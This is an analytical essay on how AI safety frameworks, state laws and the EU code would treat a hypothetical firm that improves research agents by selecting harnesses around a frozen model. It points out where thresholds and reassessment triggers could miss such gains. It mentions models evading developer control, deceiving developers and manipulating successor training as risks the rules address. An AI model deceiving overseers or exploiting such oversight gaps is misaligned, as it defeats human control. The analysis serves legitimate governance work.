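Leading AI companies have set safety thresholds that a selection programme would cross if it made AI research much faster. The laws passed so far deal mainly with the harm that AI systems might do, and none of them limits the speed of research. Some rules apply only if a system does something specific, such as copying or modifying itself. A developer on step 2 of the scale can avoid these rules because no agent does either. Other rules cover outcomes such as faster research, however the developer achieved them.

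A hypothetical firm trains a large model and then freezes it. For six months, a fixed outside model writes 5,000 harnesses, and the firm keeps those that do best on research tasks. The first agent completes 10 percent of the firm's research tasks without help, and the last completes 60 percent. The firm then uses the best agent to work on its next model. No weights changed during the search, and no agent edited itself.

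### Two tests in each company's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are voluntary policies for managing severe risks. Each has a threshold for automated AI research with two tests: whether AI could replace the company's researchers, and whether progress has sped up.

| Company | Replacement test | Speed test |
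|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, plausibly due in large part to automated research |
| Google | AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" after the company used the AI in development |
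| OpenAI (its "Critical" level) | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | A generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

All six tests concern outcomes, so using selection does not exempt the firm from them. OpenAI describes its Critical level as recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic says its threshold should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", but neither threshold requires a system to rewrite itself.

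An agent that completes 60 percent of research tasks doesn't meet Anthropic's or OpenAI's replacement test. Google's test is less clear because "any" could mean every team or just one. The agent falls short on the first reading, but on the second it could cross the threshold by taking over the work of a small group whose tasks happen to suit it.

The speed tests depend on how much the agent speeds up development of the next model. Anthropic's test, a doubled rate of progress, is stricter than it sounds. In its example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, a 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If the firm's agent raised the yearly gain from 9-fold to 40-fold, the rate would be ln 40 / ln 9 ≈ 1.7 times normal, still below the threshold. Anthropic also points out that doubling researchers'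 productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. However, the test is also met if Anthropic expects a doubling that hasn't happened yet.

A July 2026 revision narrowed the test. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI agents, but the agents kept it steady. They would have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect progress that keeps accelerating, and a steady trend may simply continue.

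OpenAI's speed test would take effect later still. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, calculates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the company had to act, which would take roughly seven months at five times the normal speed. The post also objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a generation of improvement or "several months", and that no outside evaluator checked this category for GPT-5.5. It proposes halting when METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, finds that they can complete two-month tasks half the time. This would be easier to measure, but it would catch the firm's agent only if the evaluators ran the evolved harness and not just the frozen model in their own harness.

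Both companies also have lower thresholds that the agent would probably cross first. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level when it helps researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to act on their own and use subterfuge. It expects this threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they could manipulate how their successors are trained.

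Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop the search. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level. Google requires its deployment safeguards for outside release and risky internal use, but not for "further development". Google might therefore need approval to use the winning agent but not to continue the search. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

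### A new agent without a new model

The policies differ more in when they require a company to reassess a system. Google checks for material changes in capability when it completes a post-training run. A frozen model has no such runs, so this routine check could miss a gain that came entirely from the harness, unless Google had anticipated that harness in its tests. Google does try to test models with suitable harnesses, and it can also use evidence of its own research progress. It expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone".

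Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a large gain from harnesses should eventually appear in one. But Anthropic could start and finish a search between two reports. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internally deployed *model* poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. It's unclear whether an old model in a new harness counts. Anthropic's 2024 policy addressed this more directly by requiring a new assessment after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements".

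OpenAI's framework fits development by selection best because it applies to agents as well as models. It covers important agents that the company uses only internally, if they substantially advance what AI can do. These terms may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A later OpenAI proposal would fit the case worse. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, the company suggests basing shared industry thresholds on *perplexity*, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

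perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next, and N is the number of fragments. If every probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8. The harness doesn't appear in the formula, so the frozen model would have the same perplexity after 5,000 harnesses as before. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges a related weakness, which is that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The "other evaluations" would have to detect all of this firm's improvement.

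Security rules also focus on the model. Google recommends stronger protection against theft of the weights once AI accelerates research, but less protection than it otherwise might, because it expects the system around the model to matter so much. By that reasoning, the harness needs protection too. It may be only a few files of text and code, and earlier experiments showed that an evolved harness can work well with a different model.

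### State and European law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training that modifies the model. A harness search doesn't modify the model, so the operations it uses don't count toward that threshold. Even if they did, they would add little. If each of the 5,000 harnesses attempts 1,000 tasks and processes a million tokens per task, with a model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, the search uses 10²⁴ operations, or 1 percent of the threshold.

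If the frozen model is already above the threshold and the firm has more than $500 million in annual revenue, the Act does cover the agent. The firm must publish how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of its models and from models that get around oversight. These are risks of harm such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading its developer's control. Faster research alone doesn't count as a catastrophic risk. The firm must also report a model that deceives it to undermine the firm's controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This duty would still apply if selection had favoured the deception.

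New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to follow California's law closely. Illinois also has a frontier-AI law. In a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind "the three strongest state-level frontier AI safety laws" ask companies to agree on a framework for pacing development. They call coordinated pacing "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. So the sponsors don't rely on their own laws to control the speed of AI research. The statement doesn't establish what other duties the Illinois law would place on the firm in this case.

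The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary way of complying with the EU AI Act, comes closer to the subject. Companies that sign it must assess the risk of losing control of a model. The code lists self-replication, self-improvement and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI systems as possible sources of this risk, and the ability to automate AI research as a capability to consider. It therefore covers both mechanisms and outcomes, but it sets no speed at which a company must stop and leaves companies to define their own risk tiers. It might not apply to a model that the firm uses only internally, because such a model may not count as placed on the European market.

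OpenAI gives AI self-improvement its own risk category only in its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the California law and the European code. The risk tiers in that document cover cyber offence, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### The red line on copying and improvement

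In Beijing in 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed a red line based on how AI systems are copied or improved. Under it, no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes making exact copies and creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

The firm's agents don't copy or improve themselves, but the part about new systems could apply because the fixed outside model creates new AI systems, some of them more capable than anything the firm had before. Whether the firm has crossed the line then depends on what counts as approval. Its decision to start the search may be enough. If people must approve each new system, the firm has crossed the line thousands of times, since nobody reviewed most of the 5,000 harnesses before they ran.

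For this red line, approval matters more than whether an agent improves by selection or self-redesign. A self-editing agent would stay within it if developers approved every version. The words "be able to" also make the rule stricter than a ban on unapproved copying. An agent bred for programming could cross the line without ever trying to copy itself, if it knew how to do so on another computer and had the tools.

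### What "automated AI development" means

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The statement is brief and doesn't call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Its central request, quoted in Fortune (2026), is for the US to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune calls the language "slightly vague", and the quoted request doesn't define automated AI development. It could mean AI developing AI without people, or any development in which AI does much of the work. The harness search fits the broader meaning from the start, but it fits the narrower one only if people leave the decisions to the software.

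*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's endorsement, which refers instead to "AI acceleration for frontier model development". Under that wording, selecting harnesses across generations would matter only once the winning harness helped to build a new model.

Anthropic's chief executive made a more definite proposal in November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) says the limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait that begins when training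 ends.

A wait that begins when training ends affects a frozen model only once. The firm would wait 14 or even 90 days and then start its six-month search. By the end, the agent would complete six times as many research tasks as when the wait began, but the firm would not have to wait again because it had done no new training. A rule could instead require a new wait whenever an agent's results on research tasks rise by a set amount. Two of Amodei's other proposals would still apply: a risk assessment that covers internal use, and a power for authorities to block a model's training or operation if its capabilities pass set limits without matching progress on safety.

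A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, which Casar describes as "AI too powerful for humans to control". That description concerns the resulting AI rather than how it was developed, so developing an agent by selection would not avoid the ban. Someone would still have to determine whether people could control a given agent.

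### Records of lineages and limits on copies

None of these rules specifically requires a developer to record which agent descended from which. Anthropic's plans come closest. Once AI can automate the company's research, Anthropic intends to keep logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. A harness search would presumably count as one of these activities, but the logs would show lineages only if they recorded each variant's parent and the edit that produced it. Many search programs already save this information in their archives, so requiring it would add little burden.

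Limits on replication have weakened. Anthropic's original 2023 policy treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024, the company changed this to a "checkpoint" that led only to further tests and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the abilities it had described were dangerous enough to require those safeguards. The current policy has no separate threshold for replication. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI lists autonomous replication as a research category, which means the company still considers the risk too poorly understood to track with fixed thresholds.

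These texts therefore provide little of the complete human control over AI reproduction that the biologists called for in PNAS. The red line would restrict copies that an agent makes without approval, but no rule limits how many copies the firm itself makes. The firm could run 10,000 copies of its best agent, and probably only the speed tests in the company policies would detect the difference.
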